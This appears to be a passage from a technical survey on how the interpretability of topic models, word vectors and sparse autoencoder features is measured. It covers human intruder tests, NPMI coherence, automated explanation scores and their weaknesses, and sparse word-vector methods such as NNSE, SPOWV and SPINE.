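Judges can find an intruder even when the top words don't fit together, if the intruder is very far from all of them. Morstatter and Liu therefore asked judges to pick two words that don't belong. In a coherent topic, judges find the intruder but scatter their other choice over the remaining words. In a less coherent one, they agree on a particular word. For example, every judge found "diesel" among "methods", "data", "information", "analysis" and "large", which gave the topic perfect model precision, but they also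 all picked "large". Judges also scatter their choices when a topic's words are random, so this test works only together with model precision. Morstatter and Liu concluded that high model precision is necessary for a readable topic but not sufficient.

The test also covers only one topic at a time, so it would not reveal that a model's 50 coherent topics are nearly all the same. Prouteau and colleagues addressed this by showing people eight words and asking whether they came from one topic or two. Top2Vec did best on this task, although its word intrusion score, 69 percent, was the lowest of the six models. A large SAE dictionary could also contain many near-duplicates because of its split features.

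### Intruder tests for sparse autoencoders

Researchers soon used the word intrusion test on word vectors. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), for example, combined a dimension's top four words with a word from its bottom half that ranked in the top 10 percent of another dimension. SAE features need a different format because they activate on tokens in context. A list of tokens would not show whether a feature responds to "bank" everywhere or only in texts about rivers.

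Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, replaced the words with short passages. Most evaluations of SAE features score a written explanation, as Cunningham and colleagues did, so a low score can mean either that the feature is unreadable or that the explanation is poor. Paulo and Belrose also doubted that a readable feature's meaning must fit into a sentence. In their view, a feature is readable if a person can tell examples that activate it from examples that don't, even if they can't put the difference into words.

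Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on four layers of a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. In each test, a judge saw five passages of 32 tokens. Four contained tokens that activated the feature, and the fifth, the intruder, activated other features but not this one. They highlighted the active tokens in the four passages and a similar number of randomly chosen tokens in the intruder. To look beyond the strongest examples, they divided each feature's activations into ten equal groups by strength, called deciles, and took the four active passages in each test from one randomly chosen decile.

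The human judges were the researchers themselves. On 56 features, they found the intruder 65 percent of the time on average, or 0.56 after correcting for the 20 percent expected from guessing. On the strongest activations, they found it 78 percent of the time, or 0.73 after correction. They scored above 80 percent on a third of the features and below 30 percent on one in seven.

These figures are lower than the 69 to 90 percent that Prouteau and colleagues reported for topic models in a test with the same chance level. The 78 percent for strong activations is within that range, and it is the fairer comparison because topic tests use only the top words. But passages are harder to compare than single words, and the two studies used different materials and judges, so their results can't show which method is more readable. People also didn't judge neurons or random directions from SmolLM2, so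 the 65 percent is evidence that many SAE features are readable, but not that they are more readable than either of those.

### Do people and models agree?

Paulo and Belrose gave the same test to several language models. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores across the 56 features. People usually scored higher than the model, which suggests that the model was not succeeding by using patterns too complicated for people to notice. The small model Llama 3.1 8b did worse. It found the intruder only 27 percent of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the human scores.

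Two people judged the same 40 features, and their judgments had a correlation of 0.87. Claude's correlations with them were 0.86 and 0.69, so it agreed with one person about as well as the two people agreed with each other, and clearly less with the other. This comparison used only three to five tests per feature, and even in the main study most features had only 10 to 20 human tests. With 10 tests and a true success rate of 65 percent, the standard error is 15 percentage points, so the scores are much more reliable for a set of features than for any single one.

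### Readability across activation strengths

Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower for activations in the weakest decile than for those in the strongest, although it stayed well above chance. For the most readable features, it stayed above 75 percent even in the weak deciles, but it fell more sharply for the others. People who choose labels from the strongest examples alone will therefore overestimate how well many labels fit, and they can't tell in advance which features this affects.

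Paulo and Belrose also tested whether a feature keeps the same meaning at different strengths. In this version of the task, all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different decile of activation strength. If the feature only marked whether something was present, the judge could only guess. If its value measured a degree, such as how angry a text is, the judge should find a strong example among weak ones as easily as a weak one among strong ones.

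The judge, Llama 3.1 70b, found a very weak example among very strong ones 51 percent of the time. It found a very strong example among very weak ones only about 13 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because the weak examples were a mixed group, so the strong one looked like the clearest case and the judge picked one of the others. Many features thus seem to become less definite in meaning as they weaken, as critics of top-word lists would expect. The study did not repeat this version of the test with human judges, so part of the pattern may come from the judge model.

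### Passing for a superficial reason

The highlighted tokens can make an SAE intruder test too easy. Suppose a feature is active on the word "after" only when it describes a chase. The four active passages all have "after" highlighted, and the intruder has a different word highlighted, so a judge can pick out the intruder without reading the context. The test would give the same result for a feature that is active on every "after".

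Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, found strong signs of this problem in a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Their language model judge saw five stretches of protein with some amino acids highlighted, and it found the intruder 34.3 percent of the time over 141 features. A simple rule that compared only which amino acids were highlighted reached 36.3 percent. Of the 17 features that passed with the language model, 16 also passed with the rule. Jedryszek and Crook had told the judge to look at the amino acids first, which may have encouraged it to ignore the rest.

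A feature for one amino acid can be readable, so these passes aren't necessarily mistakes, but they provide little evidence about whether a feature depends on context. Jedryszek and Crook recommend intruders that contain the same amino acid in a different context. For a language model, the equivalent would be an intruder with the same highlighted word, such as "after" in a sentence about dinner. This refines the 2009 rule, which matched the intruder to the top words only by requiring it to be common elsewhere.

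### Human studies in 2026

Several human studies of SAE features from 2026 tested written interpretations instead of using intruders:

- In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three people read an explanation of each of 50 features and chose which of two texts activated it. With the best explanation method, they were right 43.67 times out of 50 on average, or 87 percent. Because guessing gives 50 percent, the corrected score is 0.75.
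- In *C²R* (2026), three people predicted activations for 30 features. Their answers matched those of the model GPT-5-mini 97.3 percent of the time, but the correlation between human and model scores was only 0.74.
- In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated how plausible the interpretations of 40 features were. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.865 and differed by at most one point for 92.5 percent of the features.

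These results are encouraging, but they concern a feature and its interpretation together. Two raters can also agree without either being able to predict the feature's activity, since both may find the same wrong interpretation plausible.

Human tests remain small because they take so much work. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of image models, 21 people judged only two features, one for bare branches and one for bodies of water. For each feature, they named the concept and then gave 16 scores to each of ten images. The intruder test is quicker but would still be impractical for a whole dictionary. The largest SAE that Leask and colleagues trained has 98,304 features, so ten tests per feature would require almost a million human answers.

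## Can an automatic score replace the human judge?

Soon after Chang and colleagues introduced the intrusion tests, researchers began looking for formulas to predict the judges' answers, because human tests take so much work. Most of these formulas are based on the idea that words about the same subject tend to appear close together. A coherence score measures how much more often each pair of a topic's top words appears together in a large collection of text than it would by chance.

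The usual version is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(w_i, w_j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(w_i, w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i, w_j)}$$

$P(w_i)$ is the share of short stretches of text, usually ten words long, that contain $w_i$, and $P(w_i, w_j)$ is the share that contain both words. The numerator is pointwise mutual information (PMI), with negative values left in. If two words only ever appear together, their PMI equals $-\log P(w_i, w_j)$, which is larger for rarer words. Dividing by this quantity gives every such pair a score of 1. A pair scores 0 if its words appear together as often as chance predicts, and −1 if they never appear together. The topic's score is the average over all pairs of its top words.

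Suppose a collection has 100,000 stretches of text. "Film" appears in 1,000 of them, "actor" in 500, "tax" in 1,000 and "director" in 800.

| Pair | Together by chance | Actually together | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| film, actor | 5 | 200 | 0.59 |
| film, tax | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| actor, tax | 5 | 2 | −0.08 |
| film, director | 8 | 160 | 0.47 |
| actor, director | 4 | 60 | 0.37 |

The topic "film, actor, tax" averages 0.17, and "film, actor, director" averages 0.47.

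### Early agreement with people

*Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence* (Newman, Lau and colleagues, 2010) compared 15 automatic measures with people's scores for topics from news articles and books. On the news topics, PMI with counts from Wikipedia had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the human scores, almost the same as the judges' agreement with each other (0.79). Measures that used WordNet, a hand-built database of word meanings, reached 0.38 at best. Newman and colleagues chose the collections to produce both good and bad topics, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

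A year later, Mimno, Wallach and colleagues (2011), in *Optimizing Semantic Coherence in Topic Models*, tried a score that needs no outside text. It counts documents in the collection that the model itself was fitted to:

$$C = \sum_{m=2}^{M} \sum_{l=1}^{m-1} \log \frac{D(v_m, v_l) + 1}{D(v_l)}$$

Here $v_1, \dots, v_M$ are the topic's top words in order, $D(v_l)$ is the number of documents that contain $v_l$, and $D(v_m, v_l)$ is the number that contain both words. The top three words of one topic from biomedical abstracts were "aging", "lifespan" and "globin". "Aging" appears in 487 abstracts, and just over 50 of those also contain "lifespan", so this pair contributes about −2.2. None of the 487 contains "globin", a blood protein, so that pair contributes log(1/487), or −6.2.

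Two experts from the US National Institutes of Health had rated 148 topics from this collection, 90 of them as good. For a randomly chosen pair of one good topic and one worse topic, the score ranks the good one higher 87 percent of the time. Ranking by the number of words assigned to each topic puts the good one higher 79 percent of the time, and ranking by PMI only 64 percent. This is an early sign that the best formula may depend on the collection.

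The experts also described a defect that the intruder test can miss. In a "chained" topic, a shared word links two unrelated subjects, as "acids" links "fatty" and "nucleic". Eight of ten judges found the intruder "virus" in a chained topic about cannabinoids, although the experts had rated that topic as poor. A coherence score can catch such topics because words from the two subjects rarely appear in the same document.

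*Machine Reading Tea Leaves* (Lau, Newman and Baldwin, 2014) found that several automatic scores agreed with both human ratings and intruder tests, especially when the scores were averaged over all of a model's topics. NPMI then became the standard way to compare topic models.

### The score moves to neural topic models

This evidence came from LDA and similar models. Later topic models used neural networks, and many started from word vectors. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Alexander Hoyle, Pranav Goel and colleagues surveyed 40 papers on neural topic models. All 40 claimed more coherent topics than earlier methods, but none had tested coherence with people. Among the papers that used an automatic coherence score, 72 percent used NPMI, but only 28 percent stated which collection the counts came from. Only five of the 40 had tuned every model they compared.

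There was also a theoretical reason to doubt the score. Levy and Goldberg had shown that word vectors implicitly factor a table of PMI values, so a model built on them might get a high NPMI even if readers learned little about the documents from it.

Hoyle and colleagues retrained three models on Wikipedia articles and on *New York Times* articles: LDA; D-VAE, a neural relative of LDA; and ETM, which builds its topics from word vectors. They tried 164 settings for each type of model, kept the one with the highest NPMI, and took 50 topics from each. At least 15 paid workers judged each topic in each of two tasks, compared with eight in the study by Chang and colleagues. In one task, they rated the topic's top ten words on a three-point scale. In the other, they looked for an intruder placed among five of those words.

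By NPMI, D-VAE was the clear winner and LDA came second. The human results were closer and depended on the task: D-VAE did better in the intruder test, while the ratings favoured LDA. For single topics, the rank correlation between NPMI and the human scores was between 0.17 and 0.48, depending on the task, the collection and the source of the counts. Some of the largest disagreements were these:

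| Some of the top words | Model | NPMI | Mean rating (1–3) | Intruder found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev | D-VAE | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year | LDA | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare | D-VAE | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| city, mayor, state, new_york | LDA | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

NPMI tends to be high for specialist words that nearly always appear together, such as the abbreviations in company results. Workers said they knew the words more than 90 percent of the time for LDA and ETM, but only 70 percent of the time for D-VAE. Leaving out the workers who didn't know the words raised D-VAE's human scores, but NPMI still exaggerated the differences between models. Human tests can also miss a coherent topic. Most workers failed to find the intruder in the "bedroom" topic, which comes from property listings and makes sense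 to someone who knows the newspaper.

To measure how often automatic scores are misleading, Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and treated them as two models. In 31 to 48 percent of the cases where NPMI differed significantly between the sets, the human scores showed no matching difference. The lowest rate for any automatic score was 19 percent, for a measure that uses much longer stretches of text.

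The choice of topics, rather than the use of neural models, may explain the drop from 0.78 in 2010. Correlations shrink when the items are all of similar quality, and these topics came from models selected for high NPMI, whereas Newman and colleagues had sought variety. But developers also have to make comparisons within a narrow range, because they choose between models that are all fairly good. They often tune on the score itself, as happened with SPINE, a method for sparse word vectors. The score can then rise because tuning exploits its weaknesses.

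### Language models take the intruder test

One can give the human task to a language model instead of using a formula. Musil and Mareček (2024) did this for 512-dimensional word2vec vectors in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*. They tested both ends of every dimension before and after independent component analysis (ICA), for a total of 1,024 tests per version. Each test had four words from one end of a dimension and an intruder that ranked high or low on another dimension.

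| Intruders found, out of 1,024 | word2vec | ICA |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 205 | 205 |
| Three people, on average | 317 | 426 |
| GPT-3.5 | 292 | 467 |
| GPT-4 | 273 | 524 |

People and both language models agreed that the ICA components are easier to interpret than the word2vec dimensions. All three people found the correct intruder in 190 of the ICA tests and 90 of the word2vec tests. The ICA figures look low partly because most components have a clear meaning at only one end, so judges would have to guess on about half of the tests even if the components were ideal.

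GPT-3.5 tended to pick words in certain positions, so Musil and Mareček gave it each test five times with the words in rotated order and counted at least three correct answers as a success. This changes the chance level, because a model that guessed at random each time would pass about 6 percent of the tests, while one that guessed a word once and chose it in every order would pass 20 percent. GPT-3.5 also saw a different selection of top words than people did, so its score of 467 doesn't show that it is better than people at interpreting ICA components. People and GPT-3.5 agree on which method is better, but the totals don't show whether they succeeded on the same components.

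### From a description to an explanation score

Most automatic tests of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features use a written description instead of a word list. The method began with neurons. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published a procedure with three steps:

1. A language model sees passages with a neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description of what activates it.
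2. A language model that sees only the description and new passages predicts the activation on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat{a}_t$ and the true ones $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

The bars denote averages. Suppose the true activations on "ran after the ball" are 0, 8, 0 and 0, and the predicted ones are 2, 6, 0 and 0. Both average 2, the numerator is 32, and the score is 0.94. Doubling all the predictions wouldn't change the score.

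This method, called simulation, is expensive because the model has to make a prediction for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues proposed two cheaper tests in 2024. In detection, a judge model reads the description and decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the judge decides whether they fit the description. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates that detection and open models together make scoring about 150 times cheaper.

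Random inactive passages make detection easy, as they did for the description of the Colorado neuron. The human study in *SAEExplainer* used inactive texts that were close in meaning to the active ones. People given descriptions from a competing method, Activation Oracles, chose the right text only 31.67 times out of 50 on average, compared with 25 for guessing.

### The random-transformer control

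In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high explanation score shows that the language model has learned the feature. They trained SAEs on the Pythia models, a family of transformers (the standard type of language model) with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. In one kind of copy, they replaced every weight with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained token vectors and randomised the rest. A third kind used the weights from before the first training step.

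They also needed a case that should fail, so they kept the trained weights but gave the model a new random vector each time a token occurred. For 100 features from each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and judged the fuzzing tests.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the random copies overlapped, while the case designed to fail stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random copies scored lower than the trained versions. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose explanation scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

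Many features from the random copies respond to a single token, such as "papers", "small" or "Fest". One responds to "trainers", whether the word means people or shoes. Another responds to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and Llama described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. In the trained model, by contrast, a feature for "Development" responds to the word in phrases about economic development.

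Heap and colleagues measured this difference with entropy. If $p_w$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $w$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_w p_w \log p_w$$

The entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to one token and log 4 (about 1.39) for one that responds equally to four. In the trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random copies, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way. The trained model also had some features with both high entropy and a high explanation score, so they covered many different tokens and still fitted a short description.

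### What random networks pass on

A network with random weights still receives real text. A word such as "papers" is absent from most passages, and every occurrence starts from the same vector. Suppose the incoming vectors are weighted sums of a few directions, $x \approx Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by any matrix $W$, even a random one, gives

$$Wx \approx (WD)z$$

The random layer changes the directions from $D$ to $WD$ but leaves $z$, which records what is present, the same, so an SAE may still recover much of $z$ from the layer's output. Real layers are not linear, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data and GloVe word vectors through small random networks with a ReLU function. The outputs were at least as easy to approximate with a few directions as the inputs, and even structureless input came out sparser. Random layers thus seem to preserve structure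 from the text and to add some of their own, but it is unclear which effect matters more for the Pythia result.

The best defense of the explanation score is that the "papers" feature is readable and describes something really present in the activations. The score is wrong only if it is taken as evidence that training produced the feature. Heap and colleagues accept this, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. Their result may also be specific to language. In an earlier study of chess games, SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones, perhaps because useful chess concepts, unlike words, need not be rare in the input.

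That reply is limited, though, because researchers train SAEs to learn how a language model works, and a list of tokens is available without looking inside the model. An average score that can't distinguish features based on such a list from learned ones is a poor measure of progress towards that aim.

### Random directions inside the SAE

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model, Gemma 2 2B, and restricted the SAE instead. They had GPT-4o mini describe 200 features from each SAE and then sort 100 passages, half of which activated the feature. GPT-4o mini averaged 90 percent correct for a normal SAE and 88 percent for an SAE whose directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

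This baseline can still learn a lot. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given target. But a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with that target. The encoder was also free to learn when each feature should be active. A stricter version fixed the encoder's directions at random and let the SAE learn only the thresholds and the decoder. About 30 percent of its features still scored above 70 percent, on a test where guessing gives 50 percent. That is a useful minimum for comparison, but it is well below the result for a normal SAE.

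### Scores without reading the description

A score can also be high because of the test's design. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 Small on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with descriptions and scores. Most active examples there are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so the ninth token is nearly always marked, whereas in inactive examples it rarely is.

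Chen's rule doesn't use the description and gives the answer "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark. Its accuracy, averaged over active and inactive examples, is 97.9 percent, compared with 83.8 percent for the language models that read the descriptions. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. If the marks in inactive examples were in random positions, the rule would score 88.0 percent, and its lead would no longer be statistically clear. A rule that uses only the number of marks doesn't depend on this reconstruction and scores 96.9 percent.

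The original OpenAI data allow a different shortcut, because each neuron's passages with the strongest activations come first. On 400 neurons, predicting activity throughout the first five passages and none elsewhere gives a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, so its score is somewhat inflated.

The language models may not have used the shortcut, since they rarely followed the centre mark in the few fuzzing examples where it pointed to the wrong answer. To test whether a judge uses the description, Chen cut passages at random positions and gave the judge either the right description or one belonging to another feature. Over 49 features, a commercial model called Jev reached a correlation of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with the wrong ones. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194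 and 0.019. The descriptions therefore carry information, and the score with wrong descriptions provides a baseline for interpreting the raw score.

### Stable averages, unstable features

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, asked how much a feature's score changes when the feature stays the same and only the test changes. They varied the text collection, the random choice of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation,

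$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score across tests. A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score.

With new examples from the same collection, the estimate for detection was only 0.18 on Pythia-160M and 0.07 on Apertus-8B. For simulation it was slightly below zero, so the scores of single features were essentially noise. For both detection and simulation, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as would be expected by chance. Rewording the descriptions mattered much less, which suggests that these two scores respond to meaning when the examples stay fixed.

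Average detection scores were steadier, staying between 0.655 and 0.688 on Pythia-160M across four collections, including Wikipedia and computer code. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found the same steadiness in SAEBench's explanation score, which uses detection. Five runs on one SAE averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so a difference of more than about 0.016 between two single runs is unlikely to be noise. But the score couldn't reliably distinguish close variants of the same SAE design. It is therefore useful for comparing very different dictionaries, but a single run is not a reliable way to choose the most readable features.

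A repeatable score can also be inaccurate. Chanin checked several other SAE tests on artificial activations whose true features were known, but the explanation score couldn't be checked this way because artificial features have no text to describe. For real features, as *DECODE* (2026) points out, no correct descriptions exist to compare with, and different scores can give conflicting results for the same description.

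### Two scores carried to new models

The coherence score and the explanation score have similar histories. Researchers checked NPMI against human judgments of LDA topics, then relied on it for neural topic models. Bills and colleagues developed simulation for neurons, and others applied it to SAE features. Heap and colleagues then used fuzzing partly because it correlates with simulation, which is also an automatic score.

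Recent papers still use automatic scores. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) introduces a language model in which only a few neurons in each group can be active at once. Its neurons have an average explanation score of 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. The gap is large, but the paper justifies using the score by citing earlier studies of a different kind of model. *ScopeSAE* (2026) took a safer approach by comparing its judge, GPT-4o, with human annotators on its own scoring rules.

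Comparing the automatic scores with human judgments would have exposed the problem with topics, because people's judgments of which topics were readable differed from the NPMI scores. The same comparison wouldn't have caught the problem with random transformers, since people would probably also call the "papers" feature readable. Only running the same test on an untrained model shows that the feature needed no training.

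## Can word vectors be made sparse and readable without losing performance?

Rotation can make word vectors more readable, but it can't add any axes. Three methods from 2012 to 2017 instead each learn a dictionary of directions and rewrite every word vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. The weights become the word's new vector. Because the sum only approximates the original vector, the new one could work less well. All three papers therefore report both readability, measured with the word intrusion test, and performance on standard tasks.

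### Why a few positive values should help

When volunteers list the properties of an everyday thing, their combined list usually has 10 to 20 entries, few of which appear in the lists for unrelated things. Murphy and colleagues took these lists as a model for word vectors. Together, the vectors should cover many kinds of property, but each word's vector should use only a few. It should also record only properties the thing has, because storing the fact that dogs have no wheels would be wasteful.

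There is also a mathematical reason, which is that rotating the vectors changes the sum of their absolute values, and a sparsity penalty measures that sum. For "dog", "cat", "car" and "bus" in the earlier example, the sum is 4.00 on the animal and vehicle axes and 5.37 after the 45-degree turn, so the penalty favours the readable axes. Banning negative values rules out the turned axes, because "car" and "bus" are negative on one of them. It also leaves each dimension with only one end to interpret, whereas a reader of the SVD model had to make sense of both ends of the main dimension for "pear".

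Murphy and colleagues called their own method non-negative sparse embedding (NNSE). In its version with 1,000 dimensions, "pear" has its five largest values on these:

| Value for "pear" | Some of the dimension's top words |
|---|---|
| 0.84 | raspberry, peach, pear, mango |
| 0.25 | peaches, apricots, pears, cherries |
| 0.10 | birch, fir, spruce, pine |
| 0.08 | falafel, brownie, pretzel, pesto |
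| 0.07 | patties, slices, cubes, tacos |

A reader can tell from this list that a pear is a fruit that grows on a tree and that people eat. For "motorbike", the largest value (0.69) is on a dimension for cycling and motorcycling. The next largest are on dimensions for light vehicles (such as canoes and scooters), car sales, accident lawyers and motor racing. An accident lawyer isn't a property of a motorbike, so some dimensions describe the kinds of text a word appears in rather than the thing it names.

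### NNSE: readable, but with more dimensions

Murphy and colleagues counted how often 35,560 words occurred in web documents and in grammatical relations with other words. They used SVD to compress the counts to 2,000 numbers per word. From these vectors $x_i$, NNSE finds the directions $d_j$ and weights $a_{ij}$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \left( \Big\lVert x_i - \sum_j a_{ij}\, d_j \Big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_{ij} \right), \qquad a_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \lVert d_j \rVert_2 \le 1$$

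with $\lambda = 0.05$. This is almost the same loss as that of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The main difference is that NNSE has no encoder. It searches for the best weights for each word directly, alternating with updates to the dictionary.

In the intrusion test, three paid workers judged each dimension, and the majority answer counted. They chose from six words, so a random guess would be right about 17 percent of the time.

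| Dimensions | Intruders found, NNSE (%) | Intruders found, SVD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72 | 44 |
| 300 | 92 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 86 | 28 |

The test was somewhat unfair to SVD. Workers saw only the words with the highest values, but SVD assigns signs arbitrarily, so the readable end of a dimension is equally likely to be the negative end, which they didn't see. Even if every SVD dimension had exactly one readable end, the expected score would be only about 58 percent. SVD's 46 percent at 300 dimensions is therefore better than it looks, though NNSE's lead is too large for this to explain fully. The top words of one SVD dimension were "well", "long", "if", "year" and "watch".

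Murphy and colleagues measured performance with five tests based on human judgements, such as grouping nouns into categories and picking synonyms. SVD did best with 200 to 300 dimensions. NNSE did much worse than SVD when it had few dimensions and needed at least 1,000 to reach a similar level. The two methods' best results were also almost identical in a test that used word vectors to predict the brain activity of nine people thinking about everyday objects.

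NNSE was most readable at 300 dimensions and performed best at 1,000 or more. At 1,000 dimensions it still scored 86 percent for readability, so it came close to achieving both. The vectors are longer at that size, but there are fewer numbers to read because a word has only 51 non-zero values on average, compared with 300 in the SVD model.

The published table mistakenly gives the share of zeros at 1,000 dimensions as 99.95 percent, which would leave each word with an average of only 0.5 non-zero values. Words have an average of 51.1 non-zero values out of 1,000, so the share of zeros is 94.9 percent. The average of 1,818 words per dimension gives the same figure.

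### SPOWV: sparse versions of existing vectors

In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Manaal Faruqui and colleagues started from finished word vectors instead of counts. "Overcomplete" means that the new vectors have more dimensions than the old ones. The method, which later papers call SPOWV, minimises

$$\sum_i \left( \Big\lVert x_i - \sum_j a_{ij}\, d_j \Big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |a_{ij}| \right) + \tau \sum_j \lVert d_j \rVert_2^2$$

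The last term keeps the directions short, as the length limit does in NNSE. The main version allows negative weights. A variant bans them and then replaces every positive weight with 1, so that a word either belongs to a dimension or doesn't.

Faruqui and colleagues applied the method to four sets of word vectors. It expanded the GloVe and word2vec vectors from 300 dimensions to 3,000, a third set from 50 to 500, and a fourth from 48 to 960. More than 90 percent of the values in the new vectors were zero. They chose the settings that scored best on a word similarity test, not the ones that made the vectors most readable.

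Three judges each looked for the intruder among five words in 100 tests of the original vectors and 100 of the sparse ones. Their average accuracy rose from 57 to 71 percent. (The paper's text calls these figures agreement between the judges, but its table shows that they are accuracies. Agreement rose from 70 to 77 percent.)

Performance also rose. The seven tasks were another word similarity test and six classification tests, including the sentiment of film reviews and the type of answer a question requires. Each score is a percentage or a correlation multiplied by 100.

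| Average over seven tasks | GloVe | word2vec | 50-dim. set | 48-dim. set | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2 | 78.0 | 61.9 | 68.1 | 71.0 |
| Sparse | 79.4 | 79.4 | 67.2 | 74.8 | 75.2 |

The two shortest sets of vectors gained most. The gains came mainly from classification, and two of the four sets got slightly worse on word similarity. The variant with only zeros and ones averaged about 75.8, so how strongly a word belonged to a dimension hardly mattered for these tasks.

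### SPINE: a sparse autoencoder for words

Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, trained an SAE on 15,000 word vectors from GloVe or word2vec. Its encoder sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. If $z_h$ is the value of unit $h$ for a word vector $x$, and $\rho_h$ is its average over all $n$ words, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_h \max(0,\ \rho_h - \rho^*)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \sum_h z_h (1 - z_h)$$

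The term with $\lambda_1$ penalises a unit if its average exceeds a target $\rho^*$, here 0.15. A unit could meet that target by taking the value 0.15 for every word, which would not be sparse. The term with $\lambda_2$ prevents this by adding a penalty of 0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.13 per word for such a unit, but no penalty for a unit that is 1 for 15 percent of words and 0 for the rest.

Subramanian and colleagues also tried the usual penalty on the sum of absolute values, which doesn't depend on how activity is spread across units. With two units, for example, the penalty is the same whether one is active for every word and the other for none, or each is active for half the words. A reader can't learn anything about a word from a unit that is active for every word, and SPINE's loss penalises such units. With the usual penalty, they could reach similar coherence only with a much larger reconstruction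 error.

The SPINE paper used an automatic coherence score to choose the method's settings. High coherence came with high reconstruction error and poor performance on tasks, so it first limited the error and then looked for the most coherent dimensions within that limit. The resulting vectors had 1,000 dimensions, and SPOWV was also run with 1,000 for comparison. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then looked for the intruder in each set of five words, again with a majority vote of three.

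| | GloVe | GloVe + SPOWV | GloVe + SPINE | word2vec | word2vec + SPOWV | word2vec + SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders found (%) | 23 | 28 | 68 | 26 | 42 | 75 |
| All three workers agreed (%) | 22 | 21 | 47 | 18 | 28 | 48 |
| Average over seven tasks | 77.2 | 79.0 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 80.5 | 79.2 |

The original vectors scored barely above the 20 percent expected from guessing. SPINE's dimensions were much clearer. For "remote", the version made from word2vec has one dimension for villages and huts, one for poor and mountainous regions, and one for buttons and keyboards.

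SPINE did better than the original GloVe vectors on six of seven tasks and worse only on word similarity. With word2vec, it did better on only three of seven, and its average was slightly lower than that of the original vectors. SPOWV, the less readable method, had a higher average than SPINE with word2vec. Subramanian and colleagues describe SPINE as better than the original vectors on a majority of tasks, which is true for GloVe but not for word2vec.

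Using 2,000 or more units made the dimensions even more readable but severely reduced performance, while using 500 made them harder to read. Subramanian and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which every word has its own dimension. Anyone could read such vectors, but all pairs of different words would have a cosine of 0, so the vectors would no longer show which words are alike.

### One method, scores from 22 to 77 percent

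Judges found 71 percent of SPOWV's intruders in the 2015 study, but only 28 to 42 percent in the test by Subramanian and colleagues. Two later studies help explain the difference. *Word Equations* (Templeton, 2020) built sparse vectors whose directions are the vectors of actual words, and used SPOWV as a baseline. The starting vectors came from FastText, a later relative of word2vec. *SEMIE* (Gupta and Rao, 2021) applied both SPOWV and SPINE to vectors trained on smaller collections of text (news articles, car complaints, and answers posted on a website). All four studies used five words per test.

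| | Dimensions tested | Judges | SPOWV's length | Original vectors (%) | SPOWV (%) | SPINE (%) |
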